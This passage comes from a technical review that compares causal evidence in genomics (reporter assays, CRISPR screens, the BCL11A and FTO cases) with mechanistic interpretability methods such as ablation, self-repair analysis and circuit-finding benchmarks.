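Reporter activity is on a log scale, so an interaction of zero means the two variants' effects multiply. *Functional dissection of complex trait variants at single-nucleotide resolution* found interactions at 11% of the regulatory variants it tested in close proximity.

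In their preprint, Siraj and colleagues also paired each of 114 variants with nearly every other possible one-letter change in the same stretch of DNA. About 10% of those changes had an effect that depended on the variant, and in 58% of these cases the combined effect was weaker than expected. Interactions were more common between letters close together, probably because nearby letters often belong to the same protein-binding site.

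The liver variants near *DOP1B* show why association data can miss an interaction. One variant creates two binding sites for the regulatory protein HNF4. The second lies between those sites and strengthens both. The variants are perfectly correlated in the people studied, but a reporter assay can separate their effects because researchers build the combinations of variants that don't occur in those people.

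Such cases seem fairly rare among trait associations. Siraj and colleagues detected several functional variants in only 0.1–3.0% of the relevant credible sets, or 1–15% after allowing for variants that the assay misses. Fine-mapping models that add up the effects of variants are therefore probably adequate for most regions.

### Self-repair in language models

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, later components often compensate for part of the lost effect, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues saw it in GPT-2 Small in 2022, where "backup" heads supplied the name after the main name-copying heads were ablated. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, though it was imperfect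 and varied from one token to the next.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much redundancy can hide. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 Small favours the right name by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three main name-copying heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

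Two different arrangements can produce this result. In one, A and B are both active all the time and either is enough. In the other, B stays silent while A is active and switches on when A is gone. Every combination of ablations gives the same output in both arrangements, so the Shapley values are the same too. Holding B at its original value while removing A tells them apart:

| Arrangement | Output after removing A | Output after removing A and holding B at its original value |
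| --- | --- | --- |
| Both always active | 1 | 1 |
| B switches on when A is gone | 1 | 0 |

Gong and colleagues ran this test on the heads their method had selected. After removing the main heads, they held the backup heads at their original outputs, and the margin fell sharply, so a good part of the repair happens as the model processes the prompt. The ablation changed only the backup heads' input, since the weights that determine how they respond were set during training and do not change during a run.

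The always-active arrangement, which a network learns in training, resembles a gene with several working enhancers, or the zebrafish genes *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* calls these two genes redundant because extra *smyd1a* can replace *smyd1b*, but does not call this compensation because fish that lack *smyd1b* do not raise their expression of *smyd1a*. Repair within a run is closer to genetic compensation, since another part changes its activity after the loss. The two are only loosely similar, because a later head responds to a missing signal, while the fish responds to decaying RNA. These comparisons are inferences that the papers do not make.

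In a third arrangement, parts oppose each other. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the probability of whatever name the model is about to predict. Removing the name-copying heads leaves these two heads with less to suppress, and this change accounted for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of ablating these core neurons, they turned their signal λ down gradually, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement). The contribution of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

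contribution = own part + γ × λ

If the unit's own part is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the core signal is gone. Someone who compared only those two points would think a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the units' contributions at settings in between.

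This evidence does not show that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, a choice that may favour units of this kind. The line holds only within the natural range of the core signal, and on the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed it.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found more variety among the heads labelled as backups. Three had about the same effect whether or not the name-copying heads were present, so they look like ordinary contributors. A fourth head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name-copying heads were removed. A fifth lowered the margin by 0.36 when the name-copying heads were present and raised it by 0.24 when they were removed, as it would if it were counterbalancing them.

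### Rankings of single components

Researchers often patch components one at a time, rank them by effect and call the top-ranked ones the circuit. This ranking can be badly wrong when components interact. Suppose a model's score is 1 if either A or B is active, plus 0.1 if C is active. Single ablations rank C first and give A and B zero effect, although removing A and B together would lower the score ten times as much as removing C.

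Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, measured the problem in transformers trained on gene expression from single cells. The measure starts from a residual,

R = total effect − sum of the single-component effects

and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from its absolute value, with a minimum of zero. What remains is a lower bound on the interactions that noise is unlikely to explain. This bound was above zero in 10 of 16 pairs of runs, and its median was 0.725 of the total effect. In the either-part example, the ratio would be 1.

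A small residual does not rule out interactions, because opposite kinds of interaction can cancel. For example, a model might have one pair of parts that can replace each other and one pair that work only together. If each pair contributes 1, the total effect is 2. The single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which also add up to 2.

Kendiukhov then asked which claims that one component matters more than another would hold despite the bias that interactions could cause. Only about 7% of component pairs had a guaranteed order under the mildest assumption about that bias, and 0.3% under assumptions at least three times as severe. An order without a guarantee may still be right, and 16 pairs of runs are a small sample. Kendiukhov also measured only single-cell models, not language models.

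Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between an attention head and the rest of the model by comparing two versions of activation patching. One overwrites the head's activation in a normal run, and the other restores it in a run on an altered prompt. The interaction is the difference between the two effects. Restoring the strongest name-copying head in GPT-2 Small raised the margin by 2.58, but overwriting it lowered the margin by only 0.29. The head ranked first of 144 by one method and twelfth by the other.

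Agreement between the two rankings depended on the prompts. On a task where the normal and altered prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.996. When the prompts differed more, it was about 0.5, and in larger models it fell as low as 0.10. Restoration is not a safe substitute, because it assigned almost no importance to heads that detect a repeated name, which act only through other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interactions in 99 of 129 compiled transformers, so success on such networks is weak evidence that a circuit-finding method can handle redundancy.

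Testing components in pairs reveals some effects that single ablations miss. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 45 pairs among ten attention heads from the Mary-and-John circuit. It scored redundancy and cooperation separately, because a single combined score can hide a mixture of both. Three heads that showed almost no effect when patched individually made clear contributions in pairs.

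### Testing groups

A null result from removing one part should count as inconclusive until someone has removed that part together with its likely substitutes. Until then, the result supports only the claim that the part is not needed by itself for that outcome under those conditions.

Testing every group is impossible in practice. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. A mouse gene with eight enhancers has only 28 pairs, but each requires a new line of mice. Existing CRISPR screens do not solve this problem, even when each cell carries many guides. In the larger screen by Gasperini and colleagues, only about four cells would be expected by chance to carry guides for both members of a given pair.

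Ablating larger groups does not easily solve the problem. In several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five heads most involved in continuing repeated text. This removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 Large) and 63.7% of the models' gain from repetition, so even five heads together can look unimportant. In Pythia-2.8B, the wider group of related heads contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating all of them destroyed the model's ability to continue repeated text, but it also badly damaged predictions on ordinary text, and ablating random control groups removed 20–24% of the gain.

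Weakening the system first and then testing parts one at a time requires fewer tests. Osterwalder and colleagues did this by removing one copy of the target gene. Gong and colleagues use a similar method, though they do not draw the comparison. They remove the main heads, ablate each remaining head in turn, and rank the heads by how much their effects have grown. For GPT-2 Small, this takes 284 evaluations instead of more than 10,000. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

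The design requires a good guess about what to remove first. For mouse enhancers, the natural first guess is other enhancers of the same gene that are active in the same tissue, and for network components it is other components that write similar information to the residual stream. The design can still miss a part that matters only after two or more others have been removed. Its top candidates also included heads that are not known backups, so the candidates still need to be tested by joint ablation.

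## Tests against known answers

Most tests of a circuit compare the full network with an altered version of itself, and nobody knows in advance what the right circuit is. To test against a known answer, researchers can build a network or dataset around a mechanism they choose, or study a network that models something biologists have already measured, such as the effect of silencing a gene.

### Circuits planted in a network

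Researchers plant a circuit either by compiling a program into a network's weights or by training a network to do a task through connections they have chosen. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), trained a model with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They then used each circuit-finding method to score the importance of every connection. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the planted circuit scores higher than a random connection from outside it. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

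Ordinary language models have no answer key, so for these the benchmark uses a substitute. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. For each circuit, Mueller and colleagues compute

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

where each term is the model's preference for one answer over another. They plot faithfulness against circuit size and measure the area between the curve and 1. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score 0, and one whose circuits recovered half of the model's preference would score about 0.5.

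| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, gap (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, gap (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients followed in steps through the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Single gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradients followed in steps from the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
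| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

All the figures are for the Mary-and-John task. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small and the worst on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly there because they ran it on too few examples, as it is slow, and because patching connections one at a time misses their interactions. Too few examples should push the score towards 0.5, not far below it, but chance matters when the known answer is a single circuit. The similarity method equalled one of the leading gradient methods on the planted circuit but did much worse on the two natural models.

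We cannot tell from these disagreements which column to trust. The gap measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which several different circuits can do. The AUROC measures how well a method recovers the true circuit, but in an artificial network. Mueller and colleagues point out that hand-crafted circuits restrict researchers to fairly simple tasks. Planted circuits also seem tidier than natural ones. Only the compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' significance tests, and most of the compiled transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had no interactions between components.

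The method that follows gradients in steps from the input did best on average across all the natural models and tasks. Circuits found by replacing activations with values from another prompt scored higher than those found with averages or optimal constants, but the benchmark favours them because it scores circuits with the same kind of replacement.

### Variables from a proposed algorithm

The benchmark's other half uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find where a network stores one variable of a proposed algorithm. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. In 17 + 25 the units digits carry a 1, and in 30 + 47 they do not, so copying the stored carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B:

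| Where the method looks | Position of the right option in a science quiz | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions trained for the purpose (DAS) | 74 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected single neurons | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 47 | 53 | 35 |

Neurons are the natural baseline for an SAE because they come with the network and need no extra training, and the SAE latents did worse than neurons in these tests. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS succeeded, because it is the only method that builds its features using the proposed algorithm. Some of its directions could therefore work through mechanisms the network does not normally use. The city task limits one kind of false success because the swap should change the answer on half of the prompts and leave it unchanged on the rest, so copying everything succeeds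 only about half the time.

No method convincingly found the carried 1 in addition problems, and in Gemma-2 2B the results were at chance. These low scores are hard to interpret because the "known answer" is only a hypothesis about how the models add numbers. Either the methods failed or the models add in some other way.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition using the benchmark, reports that methods that map activations to features non-linearly substantially improved results on this half. The carried 1 might be stored in a form that linear methods miss. However, a more flexible map can also more easily fit an algorithm that the network does not use, so a higher score from such a method is weaker evidence.

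### Synthetic data with known features

For SAEs, researchers can generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features, of which there are 34 on average. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 of the features are arranged in trees. In these trees, a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. For example, "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but exclude each other.

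They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations and matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction. They then treated the latent as a detector of that feature and computed

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. These were Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct activations from small subsets of their latents. Logistic regressions trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

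How well an SAE reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to how well it recovered the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but detected the features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, making the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well. The researchers could not have measured this in a real language model, where the true features are unknown.

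Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. Its features are built as linear directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails here should not be expected to work on a real model, but passing does not show that it will. Similarly, fine-mapping looked calibrated in simulations that shared its sparse prior, but not in simulations with many small effects.

The synthetic data reproduce several patterns from real SAEs, including the good detection and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can set the simulation to match. The simulation also has no later layers that could use a feature, so the benchmark cannot test causal claims.

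### Trivial baselines for models of cells

Interpretability claims about single-cell models can be checked against independent biological experiments. These models are transformers trained on measurements of gene expression in millions of individual cells. They treat genes roughly as a language model treats words, and learn to predict hidden genes or expression values. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of expression, and scGPT receives the expression values. Several groups have interpreted the attention weights between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. A CRISPRi screen can test that interpretation because it shows which genes' expression changes when an experimenter silences a given gene.

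Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* reports 153 tests of such claims, 95 of them with P-values. The central test covered 280 genes silenced in K562 leukaemia cells and 1,999 genes that might respond to each silencing, for a total of 559,720 gene pairs. Attention weights from Geneformer predicted which genes responded with an AUROC of 0.704. Correlation between the two genes' expression did about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.703.

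Both scored lower than a much simpler predictor, the variance of a gene's expression across untreated cells. In a test on 151 silenced genes, this variance scored 0.881, although it gives the same ranking whichever gene the experimenter silenced. This is probably because some genes respond to almost any disturbance and changes in some genes are easier to detect. An attention score that happens to be high for those genes will appear to capture gene regulation.

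To find out whether attention adds anything, Kendiukhov measured its incremental value:

incremental value = AUROC(simple predictors + attention) − AUROC(simple predictors)

The simple predictors were the responding gene's average expression, its variance and how often the measurement failed to detect it. Together they scored 0.895 on silenced genes that were not used to fit the regression. Adding attention changed the score by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0. More flexible statistical models and harder train-test splits gave much the same result.

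Beating a weak baseline can make a method look more useful than it is. In a line of retinal cells, attention outperformed correlation, 0.747 to 0.658, but the simple predictors scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Attention beat correlation because it tracked the simple properties more closely. Some transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) may be exceptions to these averages, since the model's attention scores identified known targets better than chance for 7 of 18.

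The same check is easy to run on a language model. Before claiming that an SAE latent predicts refusals, a researcher could measure how much adding the latent improves predictions based on a list of keywords, the length of the prompt or a probe on the raw activations.

### Ablating the heads that match known regulation

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their weights recovered regulatory links from TRRUST, a curated database. Zeroing the best heads seemed to do no harm:

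| Heads set to zero | AUROC | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.704 | |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | No |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 | No |

Ineffective ablation did not seem to be the reason. In a related experiment that made the attention weights of ten heads uniform, intervening on top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as intervening on random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less for this task than random ones.

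A more mundane explanation may be where the AUROC was measured. It rates the model's attention weights, not its output, and the baseline of 0.704 is the score for layer 13. If Kendiukhov read the weights at layer 13, removing something later in the network could not affect them. Zeroing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly unchanged, as did zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, which come after layer 13's attention, whereas zeroing the MLP in layer 8 changed it by 0.005. Regulatory signal was strongest in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably sit at or after the point of measurement. Ablating them would then change the logits a lot but the AUROC hardly at all, while a random set would include earlier heads, which can affect both.

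In CRISPR screen terms, the knockdown worked, but the experimenter may have measured something upstream of it. The drop from random heads is also weak evidence, because it was only 0.007 and disappeared with 50 heads. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control. These problems don't affect the incremental-value result, which does not depend on ablation.

### Traced circuits and CRISPRi data

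*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, March 2026) used interventions from the start, ablating one SAE latent in Geneformer or scGPT and recording which latents in later layers changed. This produced 96,892 links. Many appear to match textbook biology, such as a link from a DNA-repair latent to latents for cell division, which cells halt when their DNA is damaged. In the main Geneformer run, 53% of links between annotated latents joined latents that shared at least one biological label.

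The 53% is less impressive than it sounds because it comes without a figure for randomly paired latents. Sharing one label may be easy, since some linked latents share more than 100.

Kendiukhov compared the links with experiments by pairing the ten leading genes of each source latent with those of its target and looking up the pairs in a genome-scale CRISPRi screen. The screen covered 599 of the source genes and 282,250 pairs. The predicted direction of change was right in 56.4% of pairs, and the correlation between the predicted and actual size of the change was 0.038. The predicted targets were enriched (uncorrected P < 0.05) for genes that responded in the screen for 36 of the 599 source genes, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

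Even the 56.4% may not beat chance. A baseline of 50% assumes that rises and falls are equally common, but about 80% of the links in the main Geneformer run have a negative sign. If 80% of the predictions were falls and 60% of the real responses were falls, unrelated predictions would match in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of pairs. The 60% is hypothetical, but the example shows why the comparison needs a baseline with shuffled pairs.

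### Is the explanation wrong, or the model?

Suppose an explanation of a single-cell model implies that silencing gene A lowers gene B, but a CRISPRi screen finds no change. The explanation may misdescribe the model, or it may describe the model correctly and the model may be wrong about cells. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf stress in *From Observation to Insight* (2026) that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They cite a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately, although probes found that it had not learned Newton's laws.

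The same limit applies to experiments on models that predict regulatory activity from DNA sequence. Researchers delete a short DNA pattern from the input to see whether the prediction depends on it, or insert the pattern into many random sequences to see whether it is enough to produce the predicted activity. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe the result as a causal effect "through the lens of the model".

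Two further tests help locate the fault. One alters the model to check the explanation, and the other compares the model's predictions with CRISPR data, without interpreting the model.

| Altering the model supports the explanation | The model's predictions match CRISPR data | Likely source of the mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The model is wrong about the cell |
| No | Yes | The explanation is wrong about the model |
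| No | No | Either or both |
| Yes | Yes | Something in between, such as the translation from latents to genes |

Kendiukhov takes the poor match between traced circuits and CRISPRi data as a sign that the models learned which genes are expressed together rather than which genes control which. That is plausible, and the incremental-value result supports it. But the ablations only establish links between latents. Inferring links between pairs of genes from them requires a separate assumption, which could be false even if the model represents cells accurately.

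*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to separating the two questions. The researchers examined networks trained to predict how cells respond when a gene is silenced. Each network combines a pretrained single-cell model with a decoder trained on CRISPRi data. They tested the networks in four cell lines, on silenced genes left out of training, and also fitted a ridge regression (a simple linear model) to the decoder's inputs. They scored predictions by the correlation between predicted and real changes in expression.

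| Pretrained model | Decoder, all genes | Regression, all genes | Decoder, unfamiliar responses | Regression, unfamiliar responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.377 | 0.093 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| scGPT | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.071 | 0.140 |

The decoders nearly always fail on "unfamiliar" responses, which are unlike any in the training data, so an accurate account of how the decoders work would not explain how cells work.

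Zhang and colleagues then looked for the reason inside the decoder. Its first attention layer adds almost the same vector to every cell, and the later layers use that vector's direction to identify the gene the experimenter silenced. Keeping only that direction lowered average accuracy by at most 0.003 with SE-600M and Tahoe-x1. Substituting a random direction eliminated SE-600M's accuracy and more than half of Tahoe-x1's. With scGPT, keeping only the one direction lowered accuracy from 0.337 to 0.265.

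A small set of directions estimated from the training data also preserved accuracy, which suggests why the model mispredicts responses that need a new direction. This explanation helps to predict the model's mistakes. Before running an experiment, a user can compute the distance from a predicted response to the nearest one in training. That distance had an average rank correlation of about 0.81, in absolute value, with the prediction's accuracy.

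### Anecdotal evaluation of genomic models

Most published explanations of genomic models get much less scrutiny. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract the methods of 3,575 papers and checked 100 of the results by hand. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half of the papers relied on judging by eye whether the output made sense, and under 3% included laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successes and did not disclose failures.

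They then ran their own audit, using five methods to explain how three DNA models predict where regulatory proteins bind. They tested each explanation separately against the model and against biology, because a single comparison with biology would mix the two questions. For the first test, they masked the DNA letters the explanation ranked highest and checked how the prediction changed. For the second, they measured how far its highest-ranked stretch overlapped the known binding site.

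For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, the median overlap was above 0.5 with every method in the model described most fully. For MAX, also chosen as an easy case, it was only 0.2–0.4. For SP1 and TBP it was close to zero, although individual successes were easy to find. The methods also disagreed with each other, and no two had an average rank correlation above 0.38.

SP1 and TBP show how hard it is to tell whether the explanation method or the model is responsible when an explanation misses a known binding site. Masking the top-ranked letters barely changed the predictions, which Zhou and colleagues take to mean that the methods missed what the model uses. But SP1 binds in DNA rich in G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T, so a model could use the overall composition and ignore the binding site. In that case no short stretch would matter much, and an explanation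 that didn't highlight the site would describe the model accurately.

Zhou and colleagues compare their remedy to the rules for clinical trials and arrange it by cost:

- At low cost, researchers apply at least three methods of different kinds, compare them with random scores and shuffled sequences, fix the measure of success beforehand and report results for the whole test set.
- At moderate cost, they mask the highlighted letters, compare the effect with random masking and repeat the test in different kinds of sequence.
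- At high cost, they run laboratory experiments on targets sampled from the full range of scores, register those targets in advance and publish the failures.

Under the workflow, researchers stop if the methods strongly disagree. That rule may be too strict, because two methods can disagree when they measure different things, such as the effect of a tiny change and the effect of removing a letter. Methods that share a flaw can also agree on a wrong answer. A failed masking test is a better reason to stop, since the test checks each explanation directly against the model.

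## Cases followed from association to mechanism

A reporter assay, a CRISPR screen or an ablation usually tests one link in a causal chain. Researchers in both fields have tested most of the chain for a few claims, and these cases show how different kinds of evidence can support or contradict each other.

### BCL11A: from an association to a treatment

A mutation in a gene for adult haemoglobin causes sickle cell disease. Fetuses make a different form of the protein, fetal haemoglobin, and people mostly stop making it after birth. Patients who keep making some of it tend to have milder disease, so researchers wanted to find out what switches off its production.

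The first clue came from a 2007 GWAS. *Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies* recounts that the researchers made up for a small sample by choosing 179 people from a British twin registry who were in the top or bottom 5% for red cells containing fetal haemoglobin. The scan found an unexpected signal at the gene *BCL11A*, which other teams soon replicated in Sardinians, African Americans, and Chinese and Thai carriers of a related disease, β-thalassaemia. The fetal haemoglobin trait is unusually easy to study. Variants in three regions account for up to half of its heritable variation, according to *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease*.

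*BCL11A* encodes a protein that represses the fetal haemoglobin genes. *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* reports that inactivating the gene reversed the effects of sickle cell disease in mice. Evidence from patients with mutations that disable the gene confirms its role in humans. But mice that lack the gene entirely have defective B cells and die around birth, according to *Precision Editing as a Therapeutic Approach for β-Hemoglobinopathies*. A treatment therefore had to lower *BCL11A* expression only in the cells that make red blood cells.

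In *An Erythroid Enhancer of BCL11A Subject to Genetic Variation Determines Fetal Hemoglobin Level* (2013), Bauer, Kamran and colleagues found that the variants associated with fetal hemoglobin level lie in an enhancer inside the *BCL11A* gene. One of these variants disrupts a protein-binding site and modestly lowers *BCL11A* expression. Deleting the enhancer stopped mouse red-cell precursors from expressing the gene, but B cells still expressed it.

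In 2015, Canver, Smith and colleagues used Cas9 to cut the enhancer at closely spaced positions and recorded which cuts raised fetal haemoglobin. Their paper, *BCL11A enhancer dissection by Cas9-mediated in situ saturating mutagenesis*, reports that the enhancer's function depends heavily on a few short sequences. Mice have an enhancer with the same function, but the crucial human sequences seem to exist only in primates.

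The treatment, exagamglogene autotemcel (sold as Casgevy), cuts one of these stretches. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them, destroy the remaining marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. Britain approved the treatment in November 2023, and the United States approved it for sickle cell disease that December. In the main sickle cell trial, which Frangoul, Locatelli and colleagues published in 2024, 29 of the 30 patients with enough follow-up had no severe pain crisis for at least a year. Patients were eligible only if they had previously had at least two such crises a year. In a parallel trial, 32 of 35 patients with severe β-thalassaemia stopped needing transfusions for at least a year. Neither trial had a control group, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance.

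The trials are strong evidence that the enhancer controls fetal haemoglobin in people, but weaker evidence about the GWAS variants, because the edit hits a different part of the enhancer. The variants also have a much smaller effect than the edit. Adeyemo, Ojewunmi and colleagues (2021), in *Fetal‐haemoglobin enhancing genotype at BCL11A reduces HbA2 levels in patients*, studied Nigerians with sickle cell disease and found that a key variant was associated with a rise in fetal haemoglobin from 5.7% to 9.0% of the total. After the treatment, it typically exceeds 40%. A variant with a modest effect can therefore lead researchers to a target with a large one. The treatment also did not have to wait for a complete mechanism. *Pathogenic BCL11A variants provide insights into the mechanisms of human fetal hemoglobin* noted in 2021 that it was still not fully understood how the protein silences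 the fetal genes.

### FTO: the wrong gene, then two tissues

Also in 2007, four teams independently found that variants inside the gene *FTO* are associated with body weight, according to *FTO haplotyping underlines high obesity risk for European populations*. The association covers 89 common variants that people tend to inherit together, all in parts of the gene that do not encode protein.

*FTO* itself was the obvious candidate. Mouse experiments supported it by showing that the gene can affect weight, but they did not show that the human variants act through it. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* describes how changing *Fto* expression in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates appetite, altered how much mice ate.

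In *Obesity-associated variants within FTO form long-range functional connections with IRX3*, Smemo, Tena and colleagues (2014) identified a better candidate gene, *IRX3*. The obesity-associated region within *FTO* touches the promoter of *IRX3*, hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away. In human brain samples, the variants were associated with the expression of *IRX3* but not of *FTO*. Mice without *Irx3* weighed 25–30% less, and blocking it only in the hypothalamus had similar metabolic effects (described in *FTO associations with obesity and telomere length*).

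A year later, Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues argued that the associated region acts in fat tissue. They compared the region with maps of active DNA in 127 samples and found a likely enhancer in the precursors of fat cells, according to *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants*. In their commentary on the work, *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, Laber and Cox (2015) describe how the team singled out rs1421085, which genome-wide fine-mapping later ranked first. Its risk allele roughly doubled the expression of *IRX3* and a neighbouring gene, *IRX5*, early in fat-cell development. The cells then tended to store energy instead of burning it as heat. When the team edited that letter in cells from a person with the risk allele, expression fell and heat production rose sevenfold.

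That edit tests a variant directly, which the *BCL11A* treatment does not. But cultured cells have no body weight, so the edit cannot show how much of the human association comes from fat tissue. Carriers of the risk allele differ slightly in how much they eat or which foods they prefer, which suggests a role for the brain. Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues (2021) found that several variants in the region alter several enhancers, with effects in both fat and brain. *Genetic architecture of obesity and advances in precision pharmacotherapy*, a 2026 review, attributes the association to both tissues. Single-gene knockouts may also understate the effect, because *Irx3* and *Irx5* can partly replace each other, at least during development, as *Irx3 and Irx5* explains.

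| Link | *BCL11A* | *FTO* region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant to trait | Replicated in several populations | Replicated by four teams |
| Variant to gene expression | Allele comparison, small effect | Edit of a single letter in fat-cell precursors |
| Element to gene | Deletion and dense mutation in place | Physical contact and allele-specific effects |
| Gene to trait | Mice and patients with disabled copies | Mice, with the tissue in dispute |
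| Element to trait in people | Two clinical trials | Untested |

### When kinds of evidence disagree

In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, which maps activity across the genome, assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of human DNA. A stretch of DNA qualified if, in at least one cell type tested, it was copied into RNA, was bound by proteins or carried certain chemical marks.

Graur and colleagues objected in 2013 that DNA has a function only if natural selection preserves it, and they estimated that less than 10% of the human genome meets that standard. Cells can copy DNA into RNA without using the result, and a protein can bind a site without affecting any gene. Both figures can be correct under their own definitions of "function", so much of the argument was about the definition.

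In *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014), Kellis, Wold and colleagues, many of them ENCODE members, proposed considering three kinds of evidence separately. Biochemical maps show where in the genome and in which cells activity occurs, but they include activity with no consequence. Genetic evidence shows the effects of DNA changes, but misses elements whose loss is compensated for by others and effects that appear only under certain conditions. Evolutionary evidence shows what selection has preserved, but misses elements that evolved recently. For example, a search for DNA sequences shared with mice would have missed the most useful target in the *BCL11A* enhancer.

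Two kinds of evidence can also fail to identify the same gene. In *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function* (2022), Connally, Nazeen and colleagues began with 220 gene-trait pairs, such as the receptor gene *LDLR* and cholesterol, in which changes to the protein were already known to affect the trait or a severe form of it. If nearby noncoding variants affect these traits by changing the genes' expression, studies of expression should identify many of the genes.

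About two-thirds of the genes had a GWAS signal nearby, but methods that look for a shared signal in expression and trait data implicated only 8% of the genes. Methods that predict expression from genotype and test it against the trait implicated 2%, and chromatin maps combined with distance implicated 4%. Connally and colleagues argue that weak GWAS data cannot explain these low percentages. They also reject the idea that noncoding variants act through unrelated genes, because GWAS signals clustered near these genes even after they removed the effects of coding variants. They think the relevant expression changes more likely occur in rare cell types, at particular stages of development or in response to events such as infection. The *FTO* variant would be easy to miss because its effect appears early in fat-cell development.

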